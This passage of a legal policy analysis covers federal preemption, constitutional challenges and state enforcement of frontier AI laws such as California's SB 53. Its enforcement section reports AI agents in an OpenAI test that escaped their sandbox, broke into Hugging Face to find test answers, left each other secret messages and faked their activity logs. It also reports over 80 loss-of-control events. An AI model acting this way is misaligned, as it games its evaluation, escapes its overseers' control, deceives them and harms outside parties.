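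The FTC then extends the argument to state laws. It suggests that Colorado's AI law can make a developer liable when a customer uses its model in a way that discriminates. A developer might adjust the model's answers to reduce that risk. In the FTC's view, doing so without telling users violates Section 5, even if the developer was trying to comply with state law. The agency concludes in its announcement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

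Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has contested each of these federal moves. EPIC argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that an agency cannot preempt state law with a policy statement, and that the administration was trying to get from an agency what it could not get from Congress. Senators had removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025, and Republicans left a similar measure out of a defence bill that December.

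EPIC is right that the policy statement is not binding, but the government does not need it to be. Section 5 is itself a federal statute, so a court would have to set aside a state order that really did require companies to deceive their customers. The policy statement would then be only a legal argument about what Section 5 means. Since *Loper Bright*, courts would give little weight to a new reading, announced at the President's direction, of a 1914 statute.

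Its opponents have a stronger argument about whether any conflict exists. EPIC argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer protection law, and that a company which ignores such laws is more likely to mislead its customers. In comments filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), about twenty state attorneys general argued that there is no neutral output for a state to distort, because companies shape a model's answers at every stage, from choosing the training data to the later rounds of adjustment. They added that most customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law.

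The FTC also weakens its case by accepting that a company can avoid liability if it tells users what its system aims to do and does so, in Reed Smith's summary, repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. A developer could therefore adjust its model for Colorado, disclose the adjustment and satisfy both governments. It is unclear how much disclosure the FTC would demand, and Arnold & Porter doubts that one sentence about complying with anti-discrimination law would necessarily be enough. But even if the disclosure were burdensome, the developer could still obey both laws.

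That leaves the looser kind of conflict preemption, in which a state law stands as an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that state laws like Colorado's pressure developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. A sympathetic judge could accept this, but history weighs against it. States have enforced their own laws on deceptive business practices alongside the FTC for generations, and Congress has never put a clause in the FTC Act to stop them, as the FTC concedes. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, told the agency that courts have long upheld state laws on deceptive practices unless they cannot be reconciled with federal law. Andy Jung, a lawyer there, had given a similar warning before the draft appeared, in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026).

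The dispute matters less for frontier developers than it might seem, because SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act require them to publish a safety plan, follow it and report incidents, not to change any answer their models give. The attorneys general noted that leading companies already stop their models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. If the FTC regarded such a refusal as a departure from what the user asked for, the company would need to disclose its policy prominently, and the frontier framework that California requires would be a natural place to start.

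The FTC could try to issue a binding rule instead of a policy statement. For rules on deceptive practices, Congress requires a slower procedure than ordinary notice and comment, with informal hearings where opponents may question witnesses. The FTC would then have to defend the rule in the kind of direct challenge that agencies usually lost in Craig's 2024 sample. By late November 2026, it had not finalized even the policy statement. The draft may still influence companies, because a developer facing a federal threat and a state duty has reason to ask its lawyers which regulator is more likely to sue. EPIC accused the FTC of intending that effect.

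### When an agency's approval did preempt

In June 2026, while the FTC was preparing its draft, the Supreme Court showed in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that an agency with the right statute can block a state-law claim. John Durnell was diagnosed with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after using Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about two decades. He sued in Missouri, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had failed to warn him of the risk of cancer. The Court threw out that claim by seven votes to two.

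The federal pesticide statute forbids companies to sell a pesticide that the EPA has not registered, and the EPA must approve the label as part of registration. States may regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does, but under the heading "Uniformity" the statute bars them from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA has consistently concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's longtime active ingredient, does not cause cancer, and it approved a label with no cancer warning. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the approved label as the federal requirement. A jury verdict that punished Monsanto for leaving out a warning would add to that requirement, so the statute overrode the verdict.

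Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that Missouri and Congress both required a label to warn users adequately. On her reading, the EPA's approval records its judgment that a label meets that standard. The judgment may be wrong from the start or become wrong as evidence accumulates, and a jury applying the same standard should be free to find it wrong.

The justices were therefore arguing about whether an agency's approval of one product's label is a requirement, which would displace state law as fully as a regulation would, or a judgment, which would leave the state free to make its own. Michael Herz, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* that the ruling decides this for only one provision of one statute. He points out that the opinion contains almost no discussion of policy, that the votes followed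 no familiar ideological pattern, and that the majority left open lawsuits on theories other than failure to warn.

A company challenging a state AI law would read the case more broadly. Kavanaugh mentioned in passing that uniform federal labels suit manufacturers who sell in a national market, and few products have a more national market than a frontier model. The company could also argue that the Court gave an individual approval as much force as a rule, so a federal agency that tested a model and cleared it for release would protect it from state law. Herz's narrower reading is more persuasive, because the majority would have had no text to apply without the uniformity clause. No federal agency approves frontier models, and the June 2026 executive order on cyber testing expressly states that it does not authorise approval or licensing before release.

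Under *Durnell*, if Congress set up an agency to approve frontier safety frameworks and copied the pesticide act's uniformity clause, the agency's approval of a company's framework would probably displace stricter state requirements for what a framework must contain. A vague framework, once approved, could then protect a developer from those requirements.

Justice Thomas would go much further in the states' favour. He joined the majority but wrote separately that an agency's action is not the kind of "Law" that the Constitution makes supreme. Rubenstein cites scholarship agreeing that, historically, the word referred only to acts of Congress. If a majority adopted that view, agencies could no longer preempt state law. No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, and the Court has allowed agencies to preempt for decades.

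AI companies may also have a defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability as the publisher of material that other people post and expressly overrides inconsistent state law. Courts disagree about whether it covers a platform's recommendation algorithms. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a negligence claim proceed against TikTok because the recommendations were the company's own expression, while other appeals courts have treated such algorithms as neutral tools. Chatbot answers are harder to fit into the statute because the company's own model writes them. Even if Section 230 did cover them, it would help frontier developers little, because a state that requires a company to publish its safety plan or report the theft of its model is not treating it as the publisher of someone else's words.

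### Colorado's first act and its replacement

Colorado's law on AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions has been the main target of the federal campaign. The first version, Senate Bill 24-205 of May 2024, required developers and users of these "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination against Colorado residents. In his order, Trump singled it out as a law that might force models to produce false results.

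Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop the act. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote it before any court had ruled on their suits. On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The suits therefore produced no judgment on whether the original act was constitutional, and no precedent against similar laws in other states.

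The litigation probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the outcome was not clearly a victory for the administration. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature had already postponed its start to June 30, 2026. With that date six weeks away, Colorado would have had to decide what it was prepared to enforce even without a lawsuit. Attorney General Phil Weiser was still defending the right to regulate in July, when he joined the comments against the FTC's draft.

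Colorado's rewrite of its law did not end the dispute. The FTC named the revised law in its draft because a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers. The attorneys general replied that the agency kept attacking a statute that Colorado had repealed and replaced. Both are partly right, because the stricter duties are gone but, on the FTC's reading, the part it most objects to remains.

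### The Constitution and trade between states

A company can also challenge a state law without relying on any federal statute or agency. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that a state may not discriminate against or unduly burden that trade, even when Congress has not acted. This principle, called the dormant Commerce Clause, appeals to AI companies because nearly everything they sell crosses a state border.

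The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in spaces too small for them to turn around. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import almost all of it, so the law mostly governs farms in other states. Pork producers had repeatedly asked Congress for a uniform national rule without success. In court they argued that a state may not, in effect, regulate farms beyond its borders.

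The Court rejected a general ban on state laws that affect conduct in other states, reasoning that many laws do so and that a ban would invite endless litigation about which ones went too far. AI developers had hoped for the opposite result because their position closely resembles that of the pork producers. A developer with no office in New York must still follow the RAISE Act if it offers a covered model there, just as an Iowa farmer must follow California's rules to sell pork in Los Angeles. Rubenstein calls such effects a predictable by-product of state autonomy in a national economy.

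A state law that favours local businesses is still almost always invalid. That rule gives little basis for challenging the frontier laws, which apply the same thresholds to every developer wherever it is based. California's act falls heavily on companies headquartered there, the opposite of protectionism. The closest the frontier laws come to a local preference is New York's exception for academic research at the state's universities. An out-of-state university could object, but training a model above 10^26 operations costs far more than universities spend on this kind of research.

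Under the remaining test, a state law is invalid if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices split over this test. Justice Gorsuch argued that judges have no neutral way to weigh higher pork prices against animal suffering, and that voters should decide. Justice Barrett agreed that the two could not be compared, though she thought the burden on the producers was substantial. Chief Justice Roberts and three others would have let the case go ahead. The producers lost by five votes to four, but six justices were willing to keep the test in some form.

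A challenge to SB 53 on this ground would start from a weak position. The burden is mainly writing documents and filing reports, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford, and the benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe. A judge would find that benefit very hard to measure, but the company has to show that the burden clearly outweighs it, so the uncertainty favours the state.

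Differences between state laws help a challenger only when no one can reasonably comply with all of them. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to carry curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, and the Court struck down the Illinois rule because a truck crossing both states would have to change equipment on the way. The current frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline has also met California's 15-day deadline. Stricter laws would be more open to challenge. A company trains one model for the whole country, so if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited, the company could not supply a different model in each state. New York's proposed minimum standards for safety frameworks could lead to such a dispute if another state set incompatible ones.

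Critics of state regulation want judges to give more weight to the burden it places on the whole country. Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in 2025 that state and local AI rules could restrict innovation and deprive society of its benefits if lawmakers ignored how many uses the technology has. A wider doctrine would make this policy objection a constitutional one. Its defenders could say that a Texas voter has no say over California's legislature but may wait longer for a useful model because of a California law, and that the Commerce Clause exists to prevent this kind of burden.

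State AI laws do impose costs on people in other states who cannot vote on them, but the same objection would apply to California's pork law and car emission standards, which Texans also help pay for. A state that does nothing about a dangerous model also exposes people in other states to harm, and they cannot vote there. A judge would have to weigh lost innovation against avoided disasters with poor evidence on both, and Congress can do that weighing whenever it chooses. Justice Gorsuch urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down democratically adopted laws on this ground, and the Court has given lower courts little encouragement to be bolder.

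### Free speech and disclosure duties

The First Amendment may be a greater danger to state frontier AI laws than the Commerce Clause, because these laws mainly require disclosure. A developer could argue that the state is forcing it to speak.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Judges are much stricter about other compelled disclosures. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions.

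Two 2024 rulings are especially relevant to SB 53 because they come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. It held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their opinions on contested subjects, not just facts about their services. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material.

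Much of SB 53 looks safe under these rulings. A model's release date, the languages it supports and any theft of its weights are plainly factual matters. The summary of catastrophic risk assessments is less certain. A company could argue that whether its model might help someone make a biological weapon is a fiercely debated matter of judgment, so the state is demanding an opinion. California would answer that test results are facts about a product, like crash test results, and are not political. The state has the stronger argument, though measurement is harder to separate from opinion when the tests themselves are new.

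SB 53 lets each company write its own framework. This makes it a weaker safety rule but helps it against a compelled-speech challenge, because California does not dictate the views a company expresses. If New York adopted minimum standards for frameworks, a developer could object that it had to publish and endorse a view of risk that it did not hold. The state would do better to enforce such standards as rules about conduct and keep the publication duty separate.

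The free-speech suits the press has reported so far have concerned what AI systems produce. In August 2026, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*, the Justice Department supported xAI's First Amendment challenge to a Minnesota law against tools that make fake nude images of real people. A judge had already refused xAI a temporary restraining order. One of the department's objections was that Minnesota forbids conduct that federal law allows. States often forbid more than Congress does, and that alone does not preempt their laws, but a law that also covers lawful images could still be too broad under the First Amendment.

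The First Amendment would also make it awkward for the administration to defend the FTC's draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the agency that its proposal would let officials judge which AI outputs are accurate enough (EFF 2026), and Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the required disclosures would compel speech. The FTC can answer that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial statements. States can make a similar argument for their frontier laws, which also punish false statements about risk.

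If a court held that the First Amendment forbids a state to demand catastrophic risk assessments, Congress could not demand them either. By contrast, Congress could reverse a dormant Commerce Clause ruling by authorising the state law, and it could replace a preempted state law with a federal one. Companies that say they want a national disclosure standard would therefore help make one unconstitutional if they won on free speech grounds.

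## Whether states can enforce rules on frontier developers

A state whose law survives a constitutional challenge still needs the staff, money, expertise and legal powers to enforce it. Only California has an enforcement record to judge, because its frontier law is the only one in force so far. That record is short but includes a serious accident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models, running as agents that take many steps without a human, exploited an unknown flaw in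 that service. They moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

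SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to the state office that receives such reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations' systems, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that those incidents also fell outside the law.

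Snow's reading is defensible, though the text does not settle the matter. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the incident against the definition all three states share. Because nobody was hurt, the incident could be reportable only as a model deceiving its developer, and each condition for that category was open to argument. KQED reported that the act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, which is arguably different.

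Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the incident met the deception condition, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The answer became clearer in late August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Arnold and Llerena had thought the last condition, a materially higher risk of catastrophe, would be the hardest to satisfy. Hundreds of agents breaking out together could be good evidence of a higher risk, but OpenAI could also argue that a break-in to steal test answers falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore had a respectable argument for not reporting, which is a flaw in the reporting duty. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the definition requires someone to already have the information that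 a report is meant to produce.

A report in July would have added little, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both went public well within SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline. An earlier report could have been more useful. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, and Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If the law had covered near misses like these, California officials could have known before July that the company was having trouble containing its agents. SB 53 gave them no power to stop the tests, but the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop them under other laws.

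State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's text partly supports him. The vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, however, so lawyers would have argued over similar wording. The bill's yearly outside audits would probably have made more difference.

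### What the state can and cannot see

Reports under SB 53 go to the Office of Emergency Services, not the public, so nobody outside the office can count them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was well known that no company's models had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A summary with no incidents could mean that the models were safe, that the law defined incidents narrowly or that companies had not reported them.

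The office also receives periodic summaries of risk from internal use, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes. These might have been more useful in July, since OpenAI's experimental models were in internal use in the ordinary sense. But the company decides how deep the assessment goes, and if it does none, it has no findings to summarise. Arnold and Llerena note that this gives developers a reason to do less checking. They also object that some state laws restrict the sharing of these summaries, so a warning could stay in an emergency agency that has no means of judging it.

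Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack. A stricter law would also bind its competitors. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September Wiener and two other lawmakers who have written AI safety bills, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to agree to a safety pact. They sought this voluntary agreement when only California had a frontier law in force, and that law had not applied to the hack. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch".

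### A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If the group was right, OpenAI had also violated SB 53.

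OpenAI denied the violation. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company argued the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

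To settle the dispute, an official would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant on the day of the release and whether the substitute tests were good enough to support the company's conclusion. A good lawyer can interpret the framework, but judging the tests requires someone who understands how to test a model's autonomy, and few people do. The dispute also shows how a vague sentence in a framework lets the company explain later what it meant.

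The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026 it had announced no penalty under SB 53 against OpenAI or anyone else. Prosecutors often work for a year or more before they file, so the lack of an announced penalty is weak evidence that the state ignored the claim.

### The suit against OpenAI

California did act on the July intrusion, but it used older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, then a subpoena that also covered other incidents, and on November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The main allegation is that the company tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state relies on the Unfair Competition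 Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community.

Some of the allegations closely resemble the duties in SB 53. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The state may still use SB 53 in the case, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets it rely on violations of other statutes. SB 53 offers the attorney general money penalties, but the older laws behind his two claims have the advantage of letting a judge order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the conduct.

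The fines themselves could be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a judge counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The state could ask for far more by counting each customer who read a misleading statement as a separate violation. By comparison, a single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

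No court has ruled on the claims. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the state had singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory has found. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and added safeguards. The nuisance claim is the riskier one for the state. A California appeals court accepted that theory against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Testing software is further from a traditional nuisance than lead paint or opioids are.

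The suit complicates the argument that weaker federal agencies shift frontier AI rules to the states. Since 2024 federal agencies have had more trouble applying old, broad statutes to new technology, yet California's attorney general has done so with an 1872 nuisance law. He needs a court to find only that one company broke an existing duty, not to approve a new regulation. The FTC can bring the same kind of case under its own broad statute, and by the end of September it had opened an investigation of the AI laboratories. California's advantage in 2026 came more from its attorney general's willingness to sue than from its frontier law.

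### Staff and money

The California Department of Justice asked for $4.3 million in one-time and continuing funding to carry out its new duties under SB 53. About $250,000 a year of that would go to consultants, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. A 2025 analysis for the California Legislature had put the department's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. The $4.3 million is less than 1% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties. It would pay for a respectable team of lawyers, but the $250,000 for consultants would pay for roughly one senior machine learning engineer at market rates, and probably not one who has trained frontier models.

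The Office of Emergency Services looks much larger. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). However, most of the money goes to grants, and the staff also cover wildfire recovery, emergency communications and earthquake safety. Its cybersecurity centre is the part that matters for AI. Federal money makes up $2.2 billion of the budget. Much of that passes through the office to others, but the federal administration has already tried to use broadband grants as leverage against state AI laws and might try to use this funding the same way.

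New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will instead charge its costs to the large developers it oversees, much as the department already charges banks and insurers. Suppose the office hired 20 people at $250,000 each. If five developers split the $5 million bill equally, each would pay $1 million a year, a trivial amount compared with the cost of a training run. The office would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funds. The department has some relevant experience, having required financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours under its own regulation since 2017. It has much less experience with AI research, and it will have to compete for staff with the developers it oversees.

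Illinois is having its emergency management agency and attorney general administer its frontier AI law rather than creating a new office. The law's audit requirement shifts much of the cost of checking compliance to the companies.

The closest federal counterpart to these offices is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It has staff who can examine the models, but it works through voluntary agreements and cannot fine developers or force them to hand over a model. It would need a statute to gain such powers. California's attorney general can take a developer to court but would have to hire people who could examine its models, and a larger state budget would narrow that gap in expertise.

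### Access to models and secrets

SB 53 gives state officials documents but not access to the models, so a developer that publishes a misleading risk summary faces little risk of a penalty unless an employee, a rival or a victim exposes it. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face noticed the attack, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of it only after Hugging Face told the company.

Subpoenas have helped, but slowly. Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively. The inquiry did produce some information that was new to the public, because the figure of more than 80 loss-of-control events came from OpenAI's disclosure to Bonta's office. A lawsuit is a stronger tool for the state, because a judge can order a defendant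 to turn over documents and make its engineers testify. This usually takes at least months, and by then OpenAI's experimental models of July 2026 will be old.

States have more trouble getting classified information, which includes the federal test of models' cyber abilities under President Trump's June 2026 order. Some state homeland security staff hold federal clearances, but federal officials decide what they may see. A state could therefore enforce a framework on cyberattack risks without knowing that a federal test had found the model dangerous. Arnold and Llerena conclude that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security questions, and that the federal government will take the lead on them. The problem seems most serious for weapons and cyberattacks, the harms on which the state laws concentrate. But officials don't need a security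 clearance to find out whether a company followed its published plan or monitored its own tests.

### Companies based elsewhere

California can enforce rules on frontier developers more easily than other states because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. Its courts have clear jurisdiction over both companies, and the witnesses live nearby. Other states must show a connection between the company, the alleged wrong and their own territory.

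States have sued OpenAI over consumer harms. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state circuit court in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). By November at least eight states had sued over claims that ChatGPT had harmed children or given dangerous advice. The Supreme Court lets a state's courts hear a claim against an outside company over a product that it regularly sells in the state and that injures someone there. OpenAI sells ChatGPT in every state, and each state that sued can point to residents who used it.

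A state would struggle to show that an accident during an internal test caused a local injury. The July agents ran on OpenAI's own research systems, and the company had not sold them to anyone. A Pennsylvania resident whose data was on Hugging Face might have a complaint, but it would be harder for the state as a whole to show harm. The states responded jointly on August 4, when a coalition of State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws that many of them enforce. The group included 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition was already seeking information from OpenAI on a wide range of subjects by mid-June.

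Foreign developers are the larger gap in state enforcement. Wiener told Mission Local that many of the AI models anyone can download were developed overseas. A state can sue a foreign laboratory that has customers in the state, but it will have trouble collecting a fine if the company has no office or bank account in the United States. The federal government can also use export controls, sanctions and diplomacy, which states cannot.

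### How state courts treat state regulators

*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts, and California's courts worked without *Chevron* deference long before 2024. Under *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California judges decide for themselves what a statute means and give an agency's view as much weight as the circumstances justify, with more weight when the agency has special expertise and has held the same view over time. Keith Bishop, a lawyer and former state financial regulator, said in LAist's *The Supreme Court took powers away from federal regulators* that this "hasn't been the end of the world in California". When the legislature has delegated power to make rules, judges mainly ask whether the rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose.

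An agency's interpretation of a law can also work against enforcement. If the attorney general sued OpenAI for failing to report the July incident, OpenAI would quote Snow's testimony that the hack did not meet the threshold. A judge would probably give the testimony little weight, because an official's remark at a hearing a month after the event is not a considered, long-held interpretation, but it would not help the state's case. The Office of Emergency Services would do better to publish its interpretation of the definition before the next incident.

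New York judges defer when an interpretation depends on an agency's technical knowledge, and much less when the question is only what the words mean. Whether a model's behaviour "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe seems to depend on technical knowledge, so judges may defer to the new office on it. But New York also has a limit on agencies that resembles the major questions doctrine. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. In 2014 the court used the same reasoning to reject New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks.

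A strict rule from the new office could face a *Boreali* challenge. The RAISE Act gives the office a reasonable defence, because the legislature named it, assigned it the subject and authorised it to consider further reporting and publication duties. A rule limited to those duties should survive. If the office used the act to set minimum safety standards, a developer would point out that Senate Bill 10456, which would authorise such standards, had not yet passed. The office could then lose in court for much the same reason as a federal agency.

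Courts in other states vary considerably in how much they defer to agencies. Taylor, Nolette and Frey (2026), in *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation*, found that Pennsylvania's courts defer to an agency's published regulations almost as much as federal courts did under Chevron, though no agency interpretation binds the state's supreme court. South Carolina and Georgia generally defer as well. Delaware's supreme court does not, and Ohio's judges may consult an agency's expertise but need not follow it. Several states ended deference before *Loper Bright*. Florida's voters did so by constitutional amendment in 2018, Wisconsin's supreme court did so the same year, and Arizona and Tennessee did so by statute. Texas passed a statute ending deference in 2025.

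Taylor and colleagues expect the end of Chevron to have its greatest effect in state administrative law. Frontier AI may be an exception for now, because the three legislatures wrote most of the duties into the statutes and left penalties mainly to attorneys general, who have to persuade a court with or without deference. Deference will matter more if states start to rely on rulemaking, as New York may. If a state like Florida or Texas copied the New York model, its office would be in a weaker position in court than New York's.

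### Whether California can stand in for Washington

Sean Donahue, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, told LAist in 2024 that California was big enough, and had enough expertise in state government, to make up for weaker federal protections. He doubted that smaller states could. He was speaking of regulation in general, and California's experience supports him there. For decades the state has run its own pollution and workplace safety agencies, with engineers and inspectors who know the industries.

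The state has no such agency for frontier AI. In 2026 California showed that it could investigate a developer, obtain non-public facts and take the company to court, all within four months. But its reporting law missed the year's most important incident, and its lawyers learned of the attack from the companies' announcements. Bonta seems to recognise these limits. In September he joined attorneys general from both parties in a letter asking Congress to regulate large AI models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

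California also has more to lose than other states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A governor who depends on those tax receipts has a reason to go easy on the companies. Attorney General Bonta, who is elected separately from the governor, sued anyway. That is some reassurance, but the next attorney general may decide differently. Washington has a similar reason to be lenient, but its budget depends less on two companies.

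Donahue's doubt about smaller states needs some qualification, because a small state doesn't have to do everything itself. It can read the frameworks that California makes companies publish, join a coalition of attorneys general, and sue under its ordinary consumer law when its own residents are harmed. It cannot easily build an office to examine models, but California hasn't built one either. The gap between large and small states is therefore smaller than Donahue implies, and it would grow only if California or New York hired many technical staff.

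### Auditors as a substitute for expertise

Private auditors are the obvious source of knowledge that a state lacks. Arnold and Llerena think governments will need some outside auditing and that auditors would have been well placed to gather the facts of the July attack. This idea got a partial test when OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack. Their August report is the main reason outsiders know how the agents cooperated.

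However, OpenAI set the terms, and the investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Calvin thought they had done a good job but had said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures. A regulator would have wanted to start with those failures, but investigators who need a company's permission can leave them out.

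Illinois's law would remove the permission problem, since an auditor is entitled to everything it reasonably needs. The payment problem remains, because the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year. Financial auditing shows how this can go wrong. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, and it approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts. In 2002 Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Illinois's rules on auditors' financial interests and fees address part of this problem, but the state has no such board.

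The shortage of experts also makes it hard to find independent auditors. Many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked at the companies concerned or hope to. A strict rule against past ties could leave almost nobody eligible, while a loose one would let people friendly to a company audit it. The engineers from AI companies who will advise California on its SB 813 criteria know the subject best, but their employers will be paying the auditors.

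A state that relies on auditors still needs a few officials who can tell a thorough audit from a poor one. Checking an audit report takes fewer people than testing a model, and $4.3 million might be enough to pay for those checks. The Illinois auditor must also determine whether the developer followed its own safety plan, which METR and Redwood agreed not to assess. The first Illinois audits will come no earlier than 2028.

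## The case for one national rule and the cost of differing state laws

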